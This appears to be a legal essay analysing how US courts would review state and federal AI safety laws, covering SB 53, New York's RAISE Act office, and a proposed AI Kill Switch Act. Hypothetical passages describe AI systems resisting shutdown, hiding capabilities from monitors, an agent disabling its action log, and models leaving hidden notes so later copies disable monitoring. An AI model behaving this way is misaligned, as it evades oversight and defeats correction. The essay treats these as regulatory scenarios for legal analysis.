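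When the Justice Department joined xAI's case against Colorado, its complaint relied on equal protection, not the interstate commerce argument, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research group, considers the argument "legally dubious" when applied to the best-known state laws. Writing for the group in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, Bullock (2025) says that Andreessen Horowitz is asking judges to overrule a legislature's view of what makes people safer. He points out that the *Pike* opinion contrasted Arizona's cantaloupe order with safety laws, a field in which courts have long accepted local regulation.

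Bullock is right about the general trend, but courts have sometimes struck down laws that states defended as safety measures. In *Kassel v. Consolidated Freightways* (1981), the Supreme Court struck down Iowa's ban on certain long trucks after a trial showed that they were about as safe as the shorter ones Iowa allowed. The ban had forced truckers to drive around the state or switch to smaller vehicles. A state defending an AI law should therefore have some evidence that the law improves safety, even if judges don't demand much.

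The Harvard essay instead replies that courts once doubted state internet laws because websites couldn't tell where their visitors were. A New York judge blocked a state law on online material harmful to minors for that reason in *American Libraries Association v. Pataki* (1997). Companies can now locate most users and adjust a service state by state. The essay cites *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, the 2025 decision on age checks, as support, but that case was about free speech and mainly discussed how easily children can reach pornography. The Utah ruling also shows that location tools have limits, and they are little help with a rule about how a company tests a model before anyone has access to it.

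Some critics of state regulation concede that current doctrine is against them. The International Center for Law & Economics' *State Laws with Out Of State Economic Impacts* (2025) complains of "a significant retreat" by the courts from policing such laws. The Cato Institute's *Obstruction Doctrine* proposes a separate test for laws that structurally obstruct national commerce, based on *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925). In that case, the Supreme Court stopped Washington from denying a permit to a man who wanted to run a bus line between Portland and Seattle. Even if courts adopted the test, a challenge to SB 53 would be weak, because California doesn't issue or refuse permits for AI models.

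### SB 53's safety framework under Pike

If a large developer in Texas sells its models in California and sues over the duty to publish a safety framework, it must first show that the duty places a substantial burden on interstate commerce. This is hard to show in the Ninth Circuit. In *National Association of Optometrists & Opticians v. Harris* (2012), the court wrote that such burdens usually come from discrimination or, less often, from inconsistent state rules for activities that need a uniform national system.

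The developer would argue that its framework is such an activity. It can't have one set of safeguards for California and another for Texas, so California in effect decides what it publishes and follows everywhere. It could cite *NCAA v. Miller* (1993), in which the Ninth Circuit struck down a Nevada law on how the national college sports association investigated rule-breaking. The association needed uniform procedures, so it would have had to follow Nevada's in every state. *Ross* has weakened that decision by rejecting the view that out-of-state effects are enough to invalidate a state law. The Nevada law also dictated the procedures, whereas SB 53 lets each developer choose its own thresholds and safeguards.

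The single document also helps California's case. New York and Illinois require a framework on the same topics, so a company that has written one for California has done most of the work for all three states. Each new law then adds mainly legal review and separate paperwork. The relevant burden of SB 53 is also only what it adds to the frameworks that leading developers already published voluntarily. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the state bills that became law mirror industry practice, so that addition is probably small.

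Higher costs for one company do not necessarily burden commerce between states. In *Exxon v. Maryland* (1978), the Supreme Court let Maryland bar oil producers from running gas stations, even though some producers might leave the state. It reasoned that the Commerce Clause protects the interstate market, not particular firms. The farm groups in *Ross* alleged that production costs would rise by 9.2 percent, and four justices still found no substantial burden. If SB 53's framework duty cost a developer an extra $5 million a year, that would be less than 1 percent of revenue for any company the duty covers.

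If the developer got past this stage, the court would consider the law's local benefits. Californians are about 12 percent of the US population, so most of the people the law protects from an engineered pandemic live elsewhere. The developer would argue that *Pike* counts only the benefit to Californians. California would answer that protecting its own residents is a local benefit no matter who else gains. That answer is sound, but the court would still have to decide how much weight to give the benefit.

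A calculation with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose the duty costs five developers $5 million each per year, or $25 million in total, and the catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage. If published frameworks cut the yearly chance of that catastrophe by 1 in 10,000, the expected annual benefit is $100 million nationally but only $12 million for Californians, about half the cost. If they cut it by 1 in 1,000, Californians alone gain $120 million, almost five times the cost. Nobody can measure which reduction is closer to the truth. Even with good numbers, it is unclear how far costs must exceed benefits to be "clearly excessive". Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *The Evidence Gap*, ask whether $2, $3 or $4 of cost for every $1 of benefit would be enough, and find no answer in the cases.

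They want governments to collect better data for judges, since courts now have little on either side. Until that happens, the lack of data favors California, because the challenger has to show that the law's burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive.

| Issue | Evidence the developer would need | Evidence California would need |
|---|---|---|
| Added cost | Accounts separating SB 53's costs from voluntary safety work | Frameworks that developers published before the law, and how little they changed afterward |
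| Effect on interstate commerce | Models delayed or withdrawn in other states because of the duty | Release records showing no such delays |
| Local benefit | Expert testimony that publishing a framework doesn't change a company's behavior | Cases in which outside readers found a gap and the company fixed it |

California would probably win, perhaps before anyone gathered this evidence, as it did against the farm groups. An as-applied challenge could be stronger if the developer had no customers, staff or computers in California. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by how much computing power it used in training, and the definition doesn't require any connection to the state. Enforcing the law against that company would come close to regulating outsiders with no connection to California, which Gorsuch distinguished in *Ross* from the law at issue there. A judge could avoid the problem by presuming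 that the legislature did not intend SB 53 to cover such a company.

The developer's case would also be stronger if states imposed conflicting requirements. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), Illinois required trucks to have curved mudguards while Arkansas required straight ones, so a truck traveling between the two states might have to stop and change its mudguards. The Supreme Court struck down the Illinois rule, even though it was a safety law that treated all truckers alike. If New York ordered developers to publish the details of a dangerous capability and California ordered them to keep them secret, no single framework could satisfy both states.

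## How much power a legislature may give an agency over AI

The challenges so far concern what a government may do to companies, but a company can also argue that the wrong part of the government made the decision. AI changes faster than legislatures amend statutes, so lawmakers often want an agency to update thresholds, write testing rules or respond to emergencies. A company that objects to the agency's decision has two arguments, which people often confuse.

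A company that makes a nondelegation argument challenges the statute itself, arguing that Congress gave an agency so much power, with so little guidance, that it handed over lawmaking. If the company wins, the provision is void and Congress has to write a narrower one. Under the major questions doctrine, a company instead disputes the agency's reading of the statute, arguing that Congress never clearly gave the agency the power it claims. If the court agrees, it strikes down only the agency's action, and Congress can restore it by clearly granting the power.

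Both doctrines limit Congress and federal agencies. The US Constitution leaves each state to divide power between its own legislature and agencies, so a challenge to New York's AI office would rely on New York law.

### The nondelegation doctrine

Article I of the Constitution gives all federal legislative power to Congress. Since *J.W. Hampton v. United States* (1928), the Supreme Court has let Congress leave decisions to an agency if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide them. The statute must set out the general policy the agency must pursue and the boundaries of its authority clearly enough for a court to tell whether the agency has followed the law. Congress must give more guidance for a power that affects the whole economy than for a narrow technical one.

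The Supreme Court has struck down only two delegations to the executive branch as unconstitutional transfers of legislative power, both in 1935. In *Panama Refining v. Ryan*, a statute let the president ban certain shipments of petroleum without any standard for when to do so. In *Schechter Poultry v. United States*, the president could approve "codes of fair competition" for almost any industry, guided only by general aims such as economic recovery. The Court has upheld many vague instructions since then, including one to set air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health."

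A federal law that told an agency to set testing standards "requisite to prevent mass casualties" from frontier models would almost certainly survive a nondelegation challenge. A law that let the president approve "codes of responsible AI" for every industry, with no further guidance, would look much more like the one the Supreme Court struck down in *Schechter*.

The doctrine seemed about to become stricter in *Gundy v. United States* (2019). Congress had let the attorney general decide how a sex offender registration law applied to people convicted before it passed. Justice Elena Kagan and three colleagues voted to uphold the law, reading it to require registration of those people as soon as feasible. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts and Justice Clarence Thomas. Justice Samuel Alito cast the fifth vote to uphold the law but did not join Kagan's opinion,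 as SCOTUSblog explained, and the American Constitution Society (2019) noted that he was willing to reconsider the Court's approach. Justice Brett Kavanaugh did not take part.

Gorsuch wanted to replace the modern test with older limits. Under his approach, Congress must make the policy decisions itself when it regulates private conduct. It may let the executive fill in details, or make a rule depend on facts the executive finds. It may also assign the executive non-legislative tasks, and it has more freedom in foreign affairs.

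The Court did not make the expected change in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). It upheld a statute by six votes to three, and Roberts joined Kagan's majority opinion. Under that statute, the FCC makes telecommunications companies pay a share of their revenue into a fund that subsidizes service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress set no maximum charge and told the FCC to collect an amount "sufficient" for the purpose.

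The challengers called the charge a tax and argued that Congress had to set a numerical limit. Kagan answered that "sufficient" sets a ceiling as well as a floor. A friend asked to order enough food for five people would not be following instructions by ordering 500 pizzas. The statute made the ceiling meaningful by describing who should benefit and limiting the subsidies to essential, affordable and widely used services.

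Gorsuch, joined by Thomas and Alito, argued that even the modern test requires more when Congress delegates the power to tax. He would usually require Congress to set a tax rate, though he thought a cap might be enough in this case. Kagan replied that a cap of $5 trillion would pass his test while leaving the FCC free to do almost anything. Gorsuch thought even an absurdly high cap would have some value because voters would know whom to blame.

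The majority's approach would help a federal AI office that charged developers for its costs, as New York and Illinois do. Congress would not need to specify an amount if it defined the office's work and told it to collect only what that work required.

The challengers also objected that the FCC relied on a private company's cost estimates. The Court rejected this objection because the FCC made the final decision. Congress could probably also have private auditors inspect AI developers and report to an agency, as long as the agency made the final decisions. A law that let some developers write binding safety rules for their competitors would be more likely to be struck down, because in *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936) the Court struck down a law that let certain coal producers set hours and wages for the rest of the industry.

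A comment in the Harvard Law Review, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), called the nondelegation doctrine "remarkably lax." A post on Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, suggested that lower courts might still develop the principle that broader powers need tighter limits. This could matter for AI because a general power over AI models would affect most industries. But only three justices supported a stricter test, short of a majority, so a company would be unwise to make nondelegation its main argument.

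### The major questions doctrine

The Court has been much more willing to rule that an agency claimed a power Congress never clearly gave it. *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) concerned the Clean Air Act, which requires the Environmental Protection Agency to base limits for existing power plants on the "best system of emission reduction." The agency decided that the best system included moving electricity production from coal to gas, wind and solar power. Six justices held that such a consequential power needed clear authorization from Congress, and that the phrase "best system of emission reduction" did not provide it.

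In *West Virginia*, the Court decided whether the question was major by considering the economic and political stakes, whether the agency had used the statute that way before, whether the decision fell within its expertise, and whether Congress had refused to enact a similar program. The Court has set no dollar threshold. The following year, in *Biden v. Nebraska*, it applied the doctrine to a plan to cancel about $430 billion in student debt, which the government had based on a power to "waive or modify" the rules of aid programs during an emergency.

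The most recent major case is *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided on February 20, 2026. President Donald Trump had imposed tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president "regulate" imports during a declared emergency. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that the act does not authorize tariffs. The six justices in the majority disagreed about why, so only parts of Chief Justice John Roberts's opinion are binding.

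| Part of Roberts's opinion | Justices who joined him | Majority? |
|---|---|---|
| The power to impose tariffs in peacetime belongs to Congress | Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett, Jackson | Yes |
| The major questions doctrine applies, with no exception for emergencies or for tariffs' effect on foreign affairs | Gorsuch, Barrett | No |
| The power to "regulate" imports does not include a power to tax them | Sotomayor, Kagan, Gorsuch, Barrett, Jackson | Yes |

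Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought ordinary methods of reading a statute were enough to decide the case. The majority noted that Congress names duties when it authorizes tariffs, and that no president had used this act to impose any in about half a century. The government could not find any statute in which a power to regulate included a power to tax. By the same reasoning, an agency told to "regulate" AI training would struggle to defend a tax on computing power.

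Despite the split, the three dissenters, Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito, would probably still form a majority with Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett for applying the major questions doctrine to an ordinary domestic AI rule. All three had joined earlier decisions applying it. Kavanaugh objected to applying it in foreign affairs, and in *Consumers' Research* he had explained that Congress usually means to give the president flexibility in national security too. The government would therefore have a strong reason to present an AI rule as a national security measure.

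### The 2023 order on large training runs

The federal government has already tried to regulate frontier AI under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to ensure that industry can supply the country's defense. On October 30, 2023, President Joe Biden used the law to order the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations, the threshold that the states later adopted. Companies had to describe their training plans, their security for model weights and the results of their safety tests.

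A nondelegation challenge to that law would have been weak because Congress had stated its purpose and the president's powers in some detail. The harder question was whether those powers covered the order. One section lets the president require reports that are "necessary or appropriate" to administer the act and expressly allows studies of whether American industry can support national defense. The Commerce Department could say it was studying an industry the military would depend on.

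A company could have answered that Congress wanted occasional surveys of industrial capacity, not permanent safety reporting for a new commercial technology. The rule the department proposed in September 2024 looked more like continuing supervision than a study, because it would have required companies to report every quarter on any large training run planned for the next six months.

The government would still have had a reasonable chance of winning, because the burden was small. The department expected no more than 15 companies to meet the thresholds, and they only had to provide information. The government's case would have been much weaker if it had claimed the power to stop a training run. The act lets the president allocate materials and facilities for national defense, but a court would be unlikely to read that as authorizing a licensing system for AI models.

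No court decided the question. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the department had finished its rule. He could end the reporting duty without Congress because Congress had never enacted it.

### New York's AI office

New York's courts have their own test for an agency that goes too far. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's Public Health Council had restricted smoking in many indoor places under a general power to protect public health. The New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, held that the statute was valid but that the council had used it to make law. It relied on four points:

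1. The council had balanced health against economic and social concerns, for example by exempting bars, instead of simply pursuing the health goal the legislature had set.
2. It had written a complete set of rules from scratch, without guidance from the legislature.
3. Legislators had repeatedly tried and failed to agree on the same subject.
4. The rules had not required any special expertise in health.

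Judges treat these points as a guide rather than a checklist. In 2014 the court used them to strike down New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks. In 2018 it upheld the city's requirement that young children in day care get flu vaccines, because the legislature had long given the city's health authorities a role in vaccination.

The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services, administers the RAISE Act, according to EconoTimes. Whether a rule it writes would survive a challenge under *Boreali* depends on how far the rule goes beyond the statute.

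A rule setting the format of incident reports would be safe because it fills in a detail of a duty that the legislature created. Suppose DIGIT also required quarterly reports on near misses, such as a model that tried to disable its monitoring but failed. DIGIT would have to decide which events justify the cost of reporting, so a company could raise the first *Boreali* point. But the rule would probably survive, because the legislature expressly contemplated further reporting and judging which failures are warning signs takes technical knowledge.

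A rule requiring annual outside audits would be harder to defend. DIGIT could argue that audits show whether companies tell the truth about their frameworks, but the legislature chose to enforce the law without them. Illinois's law does require an audit, which shows that lawmakers can write that requirement into a statute when they want it.

DIGIT would almost certainly lose in court if it prohibited companies from releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, because lawmakers removed such a prohibition from an earlier version of the RAISE Act. The legislature considered the policy and chose a different law, which is much stronger evidence that DIGIT may not adopt the policy by itself than the legislature's mere failure to agree in *Boreali*.

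A company might also question whether DIGIT has the expertise to judge biological weapons tests, since its parent department regulates banks and insurers. The state could answer that the legislature chose this office to oversee frontier AI and made developers pay for the work. Hiring people who understand the tests would strengthen that answer.

California avoided most of this problem by keeping the main decisions in the legislature. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, but only the legislature can adopt them. That protects the law from a delegation challenge but makes it slower to update.

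### A federal power to shut down AI systems

On July 23, 2026, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill that would give a federal agency far more power than DIGIT has. According to a press release from Lieu's office, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), the bill would let the agency order the slowdown or shutdown of an AI system that can cause "catastrophic harm."

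That phrase does not appear in the text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). The secretary of homeland security could issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred outside testing. The bill defines four such incidents:

- An AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- Its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
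- It hides a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

Only one of the four requires harm. The bill initially covers systems that were developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power and whose operators offer them to others and earn at least $500 million a year from them. A company that defied an order could owe $20 million a day. It could ask the secretary to reconsider and could challenge the order in a federal appeals court, but asking for reconsideration would not suspend the order.

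Suppose Congress passes the bill, and a company's coding agent then turns off a log of its actions to finish a customer's task faster. Nobody is hurt. The secretary orders the company to shut the model down for all its customers, and the company sues.

The company would argue that the statute violates the nondelegation doctrine because it lets the secretary close a major business over a trivial malfunction. The government would point to the statute's definitions of incidents and its requirement that any order be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. A judge can apply that standard, much as judges apply "requisite to protect the public health." The company might well persuade a judge that this particular order was disproportionate, but the statute would stand because the secretary would have violated it by issuing the order.

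The company has a better nondelegation argument about who is covered. The secretary must update the shutdown bill's definitions of covered companies and systems every year, so its dollar thresholds are only a starting point. The bill lists factors to consider, such as national security and the burden on small businesses, and adds any others the secretary "determines relevant." In *Consumers' Research*, the FCC could also add principles to those in the statute, but unlike the secretary's added factors, they had to be "consistent with" the rest of the statute.

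A court would probably still uphold the bill by reading the open-ended factor in light of the listed ones. Under Gorsuch's approach, the shutdown power would be more likely to survive than the power to update definitions, because it depends on a finding that an incident has happened, while updating definitions lets the secretary decide which businesses the law regulates. Kavanaugh would probably be more lenient, given his views on national security. His objection to delegations to officials whom the president cannot freely fire would not apply, because the president can fire the secretary of homeland security.

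On major questions, the company would argue that shutting down a widely used model is a decision of vast economic significance. That may be true, but the bill expressly authorizes the secretary to order a covered company to "shut down such technology." The Court asks for clear authorization, and this is clear. The argument would become much stronger if the secretary went further in any of these ways:

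- **Acting before an incident.** The press release refers to systems that "can cause" harm, but the bill requires that an incident "has occurred." A frightening test result would not be enough.
- **Stopping training.** The secretary could point out that an order "may include" the listed actions, which suggests that others are possible. But the listed actions concern running a model and giving people access to it, not training one.
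- **Closing other companies' models.** The bill allows an order against the company "at issue." The secretary could not use one company's incident to shut down the industry.

An emergency might not change these answers, because the Court refused to relax the doctrine for an emergency statute in *Nebraska*. The government would have a better chance of persuading Kavanaugh, Thomas and Alito if a foreign power had stolen the model or was using it for an attack.

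A sentence letting the secretary "take any action necessary to control dangerous AI" would weaken a major questions challenge, because Congress would plainly have meant to give broad power. But it would strengthen a nondelegation challenge by removing the limits on that power. Congress can reduce both risks by naming the drastic powers it wants to grant and attaching a condition to each.

| Subject | The bill now | Stronger wording |
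|---|---|---|
| Updating who is covered | The secretary may consider any factor considered relevant | "Other factors consistent with preventing death or severe economic damage from loss of control of an AI system" |
| Loss of control | Any unintended goal can qualify | Add "and creates a substantial risk of at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage" |
| Available orders | Orders "may include" listed actions | "The secretary may order only the following actions," with a separate line for pausing training if Congress wants that power |
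| Timing | An incident "has occurred" | To allow earlier action, add "or the secretary finds in writing, on specific evidence, that one is imminent" |
| Duration | No time limit | "An order expires after 30 days unless the secretary makes new findings" |

The change to timing would matter most in practice. Letting the agency act earlier would make the power more useful, but the agency would be acting on a prediction. Congress could limit the agency's discretion by specifying what evidence counts, such as a failed containment test that a second laboratory has reproduced.

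## How courts review the AI rules that agencies write

Even when Congress has validly given an agency power over AI, a company can challenge the agency's rules in court by arguing that the agency misread the statute or reasoned badly from the evidence. Federal judges now decide for themselves what a statute means, but they still give agencies considerable leeway on evidence and policy. No federal agency yet has a binding safety rule for frontier models, so the precedents come from fields such as pollution, broadband and railways.

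### How judges read a statute since Loper Bright

From 1984 to 2024, federal judges often had to accept an agency's reading of an unclear statute. This judicial deference came from *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984). The Clean Air Act regulated each "stationary source" of pollution, and the Environmental Protection Agency let states treat a whole plant as one source, as if a bubble covered it. A plant could then add a polluting device more easily if it cut pollution elsewhere on the site. The Supreme Court upheld the rule using a two-step test:

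1. Did Congress directly address the question? If so, Congress's answer controls.
2. If the statute is silent or ambiguous, is the agency's reading permissible? If so, the court must accept it, even if the judges would have read the statute differently.

The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), a challenge to a rule that made herring boats pay for the federal observers they carried. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote for six justices that the Administrative Procedure Act, a 1946 law governing agencies and how courts review them, requires courts to decide all questions of law. He reasoned that many ambiguities in statutes are unintentional, so they don't show that Congress wanted the agency to resolve them. A court must find the statute's best reading and reject any other.

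Justice Elena Kagan dissented because she thought Congress would usually prefer an expert agency to fill the gaps in a technical statute. At oral argument, she had used AI as an example, saying Congress could hardly see a week ahead on the subject. Roberts answered that judges can learn from an agency's expertise without being bound by its legal conclusions.

Judges may still give weight to an agency's reading of a law if it is thorough, well reasoned and consistent over time, but they don't have to adopt it. This approach comes from *Skidmore v. Swift* (1944).

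Congress can also expressly give an agency discretion. *Loper Bright* mentions a statute that requires companies to report nuclear defects that could create a "substantial safety hazard" and lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission define that term by regulation. Words such as "reasonable" and "appropriate" can give an agency discretion too. A judge still decides how far the discretion extends. The Administrative Procedure Act also requires courts to be deferential when they review an agency's factual findings and policy choices.

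### The net neutrality decision

The closest technology example is the fight over the FCC's net neutrality rules for internet providers. The FCC can impose them only if broadband is a "telecommunications service", which the Communications Act regulates much like phone service, and not an "information service", which it regulates lightly. The FCC put broadband in the first category in 2015, moved it to the second in 2018 and moved it back in 2024. Under *Chevron*, a federal appeals court upheld both the 2015 and 2018 decisions, although they contradicted each other.

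The Sixth Circuit struck down the 2024 rules on January 2, 2025, in *In re MCP No. 185*. Judge Richard Griffin started with the statute's definition of an information service, which is the "offering of a capability" to do things such as store or retrieve information. He used dictionaries from the 1990s to conclude that "capability" means an ability or power. He reasoned that a broadband company offers this capability by letting customers retrieve a film from Netflix, even if the company doesn't create or store the film itself.

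Griffin found support elsewhere in the law. Another section of the same 1996 legislation describes services that provide internet access as a kind of information service. Congress had also taken its two categories from earlier FCC decisions, which treated interaction with stored data as more than basic transmission. And the FCC had consistently called internet access an information service from 1998 until 2015, which Griffin counted against the agency's newer view.

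The FCC objected that this reading would also make telephone service an information service, since callers get information from other people. Griffin answered that a phone company only transmits what a caller says, while the statute refers to data stored on a computer. The FCC pointed to voicemail, which stores data, so his distinction is less clear than he suggested.

In 2005 the Supreme Court used *Chevron* to uphold an FCC order on cable internet. *Loper Bright* preserved earlier holdings that particular agency actions were lawful, but Griffin decided that this protected only the order upheld in 2005, not a new one. The Congressional Research Service concluded more broadly in *No More Deference* (2025) that an agency may now lose a case over a new rule even if it relies on a legal theory that courts once accepted as reasonable.

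The FCC had argued that consumers today see broadband mainly as a way to reach other companies' services. Griffin instead considered what Congress's words meant in 1996. A judge would read an AI statute the same way, so an agency could not broaden a definition of "training" enacted in 2027 merely because developers had since invented a new way to improve models.

Agencies can still win when courts don't defer to them, but their victories may not last. In August 2025 a divided Sixth Circuit panel upheld FCC rules that make phone companies report breaches of customers' personal data. The panel relied on the FCC's power over unjust or unreasonable "practices", according to the FCC's *Response to Petitions for Rehearing En Banc* (2026). All three judges rejected the agency's other main argument, based on a section about confidential customer information, according to Public Citizen's *Sixth Circuit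 to rehear challenge to FCC data breach rule en banc*. The full court then threw out the panel's decision in a July order, *Ohio Telecom Association v. Federal Communications Commission* (2026), and heard the case again in October.

The outcome of the phone companies' challenge to the FCC's new reporting duty could matter to an agency that has no AI statute and wants to require incident reports under a general power over business practices. The case also involves the Congressional Review Act, which lets Congress cancel a rule and bars the agency from reissuing it in substantially the same form. Congress canceled a broader set of FCC privacy rules in 2017, and the companies say the new duty revives part of them. *Judges Probe Bounds of Congressional Review Act* (Neenan, 2026) reports that the judges questioned both sides closely on this point. If the companies win, a vote in Congress against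 one large AI rule could also prevent an agency from adopting a small piece of it later.

### Review of evidence and reasoning

A court can also strike down a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading case is *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers v. State Farm* (1983). A federal agency had required cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts. It dropped the whole requirement after deciding that many drivers would detach the belts. The Supreme Court ruled against the agency because the agency had not considered requiring airbags alone.

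Under *State Farm*, an agency must look at the relevant evidence, consider the important parts of the problem and give an explanation that fits the facts. An agency that applied its AI rules only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations would have to answer comments that smaller models had become just as dangerous. It could keep the threshold if it gave a sensible reason, such as the cost of supervising hundreds of companies. The same test would apply if a later administration tried to repeal the rule.

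Courts are especially cautious about overruling agencies' scientific predictions. In *Baltimore Gas & Electric v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983), the Supreme Court let nuclear regulators assume that permanently stored waste would not leak into the environment, though this was uncertain. An agency estimating whether a new model could help a novice make a biological weapon would be making a similar kind of prediction.

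The Court strengthened this approach in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) required the board to study the environmental effects first. An appeals court faulted the board for not fully studying the extra drilling and refining that the railway might cause. The Supreme Court reversed 8–0, according to SCOTUSblog. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that courts should defer substantially to the board's choices about what to study and in how much detail. The law firm Fredrikson notes that judges must be at their "most deferential" when they review such predictive and scientific judgments.

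It is uncertain how far the Supreme Court's ruling in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* extends beyond environmental studies. Glicksman (2025), in an article of the same name, sees a conflict between the Court's growing hostility to agencies and its long record of reading NEPA narrowly. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) finds it unclear whether the Court clarified the old standard or created a new one, and notes that the ruling depended on NEPA being purely procedural. An AI agency could most easily rely on the case to defend a study or a risk assessment. A company ordered to withdraw a model would argue that the order deserves closer review.

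The Court has been less willing to defer when an agency leaves an objection unanswered. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), it paused an EPA plan to reduce air pollution that crossed state lines. Several states had dropped out of the plan because of other lawsuits, and five justices thought the EPA had probably failed to explain why it still made sense without them.

### A newly found behavior, before and after Loper Bright

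Suppose Congress requires developers to report every "catastrophic risk" and copies the definition from the state laws. That definition covers only risks of mass casualties or huge damage from certain kinds of incident, such as a model evading its developer's control. Researchers then find that some models leave hidden notes in shared files, and that later copies of the same model read and follow them. The agency issues a rule that treats every hidden note as a catastrophic risk. A developer sues, arguing that most of the notes are harmless reminders about failed software tests.

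Under *Chevron*, the agency would probably have won. At step one, a judge would have found that Congress never considered hidden notes, and that "evading control" could mean either escaping the developer's computers or secretly influencing what later copies do. At step two, the judge would have accepted the agency's broad reading as permissible. The next administration could have switched to the narrow reading and won as well.

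After *Loper Bright*, the judge has to choose the best reading of the statute. Under this definition, evading control is one way mass harm might happen and is not enough by itself, so the judge would probably strike down a rule that covered every note, even harmless ones.

A narrower rule would fare better in court. Suppose the rule covered only notes that help later copies disable monitoring, and the agency had run 200 trials with such notes and 200 without. The copies disabled monitoring 30 times with the notes and twice without them. The judge would decide independently whether this behavior can count as "evading control", but would defer to the agency's reasonable conclusion that it makes a disaster more likely.

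Congress could also have let the agency define catastrophic risk by regulation, as it did for nuclear hazards. The table compares the three situations.

| Question | Under *Chevron* | Now, with a fixed definition | Now, if Congress lets the agency define the term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides what the term covers? | The agency, if its reading is permissible | The judge | The agency, within limits the judge sets |
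| Who judges whether the notes are dangerous? | The agency, with deferential review | Same | Same |
| Can a later administration change the definition? | Yes, to another permissible reading | Not after a court has settled the meaning | Yes, if it gives good reasons |
| Does the rule on every hidden note survive? | Probably | Probably not | Perhaps, if the agency explains why even harmless notes matter |

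Letting the agency define the term makes the rule easier to update, though a very open-ended grant would invite a nondelegation challenge.

### Challenges years after a rule takes effect

A company normally has six years to challenge a federal rule under the Administrative Procedure Act. In *Corner Post v. Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2024), the Supreme Court decided when that period begins. In 2011, the Federal Reserve capped the fees that merchants pay on debit card purchases. Corner Post, a North Dakota truck stop, joined a lawsuit in 2021 claiming that the cap was too high. The government said the deadline had passed in 2017, before Corner Post opened in 2018.

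The Court ruled 6–3 for Corner Post, holding that the six years begin when a rule injures the particular plaintiff. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson warned in dissent that old rules would never be safe, because opponents could always find or create a new company to bring a lawsuit. In August 2025 a trial judge agreed with Corner Post that the agency had misread the statute in its 2011 rule, but left the rule in force during the appeal.

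A deadline to sue that runs from the date of injury matters more for AI than for most industries, because new companies form quickly and existing ones grow until more rules apply to them. Suppose an agency adopted a rule in 2028 for models above a computing threshold. A developer that first trained such a model in 2035 could argue that the rule first injured it that year, which would give it until 2041 to sue.

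Congress can set a shorter deadline. Challengers to many FCC orders, for example, must file in an appeals court within 60 days. But in *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), the Supreme Court held that a party that misses this deadline may still be able to dispute the agency's interpretation of the law in a later lawsuit. McLaughlin had sued McKesson, a medical supplier, over faxed advertisements. While the case was pending, the FCC decided that the law on junk faxes does not cover faxes received through an online service. The trial judge thought he had to follow that decision, which narrowed the case.

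Six justices disagreed, holding that a trial judge in an enforcement case must interpret the statute independently, while giving the agency's view appropriate respect, unless Congress has clearly barred such challenges. Some environmental statutes do bar them. An AI statute could too, but a company would then have to sue early over rules that might never affect it.

*McLaughlin* can hurt AI companies as well as help them. A developer could ignore an agency's strict reading of a statute for years and contest it when the government sued. But if an agency had advised that models used only inside a company need no incident reports, and the statute let private people sue, an injured employee could ask a judge to reject that advice. A developer that wants firm protection for following an agency's guidance therefore needs Congress to write that protection into the statute.

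### Penalties without a jury

The way an agency imposes fines can also be unconstitutional. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Securities and Exchange Commission had fined a hedge fund manager $300,000 in an in-house proceeding for misleading investors. The Supreme Court held that the Seventh Amendment, which protects jury trials in many civil cases, entitled him to a jury. The Court reasoned that a civil penalty is meant to punish and that the claim closely resembled fraud, which juries have long decided.

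A federal penalty for lying about catastrophic risk would also resemble fraud. The government would have a better argument for skipping the jury if the violation were failing to write a safety framework, since no traditional lawsuit covers that. The Court has let agencies penalize breaches of some new duties of this kind, but in *Jarkesy* it told judges to treat the exception with care. An order to shut down a model is also different from a fine, because courts have traditionally issued orders to stop an activity without a jury.

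On June 4, 2026, the Supreme Court approved a way for agencies to keep issuing fines. The FCC had fined four phone companies a total of about $196 million over their handling of customers' location data. The companies paid and then appealed, citing *Jarkesy*. The Court ruled 8–1 for the FCC, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026). An FCC fine does not bind a company until the Justice Department wins a jury trial, and the jury need not accept any of the agency's findings. Until then, a company that refuses to pay owes no interest or extra penalty.

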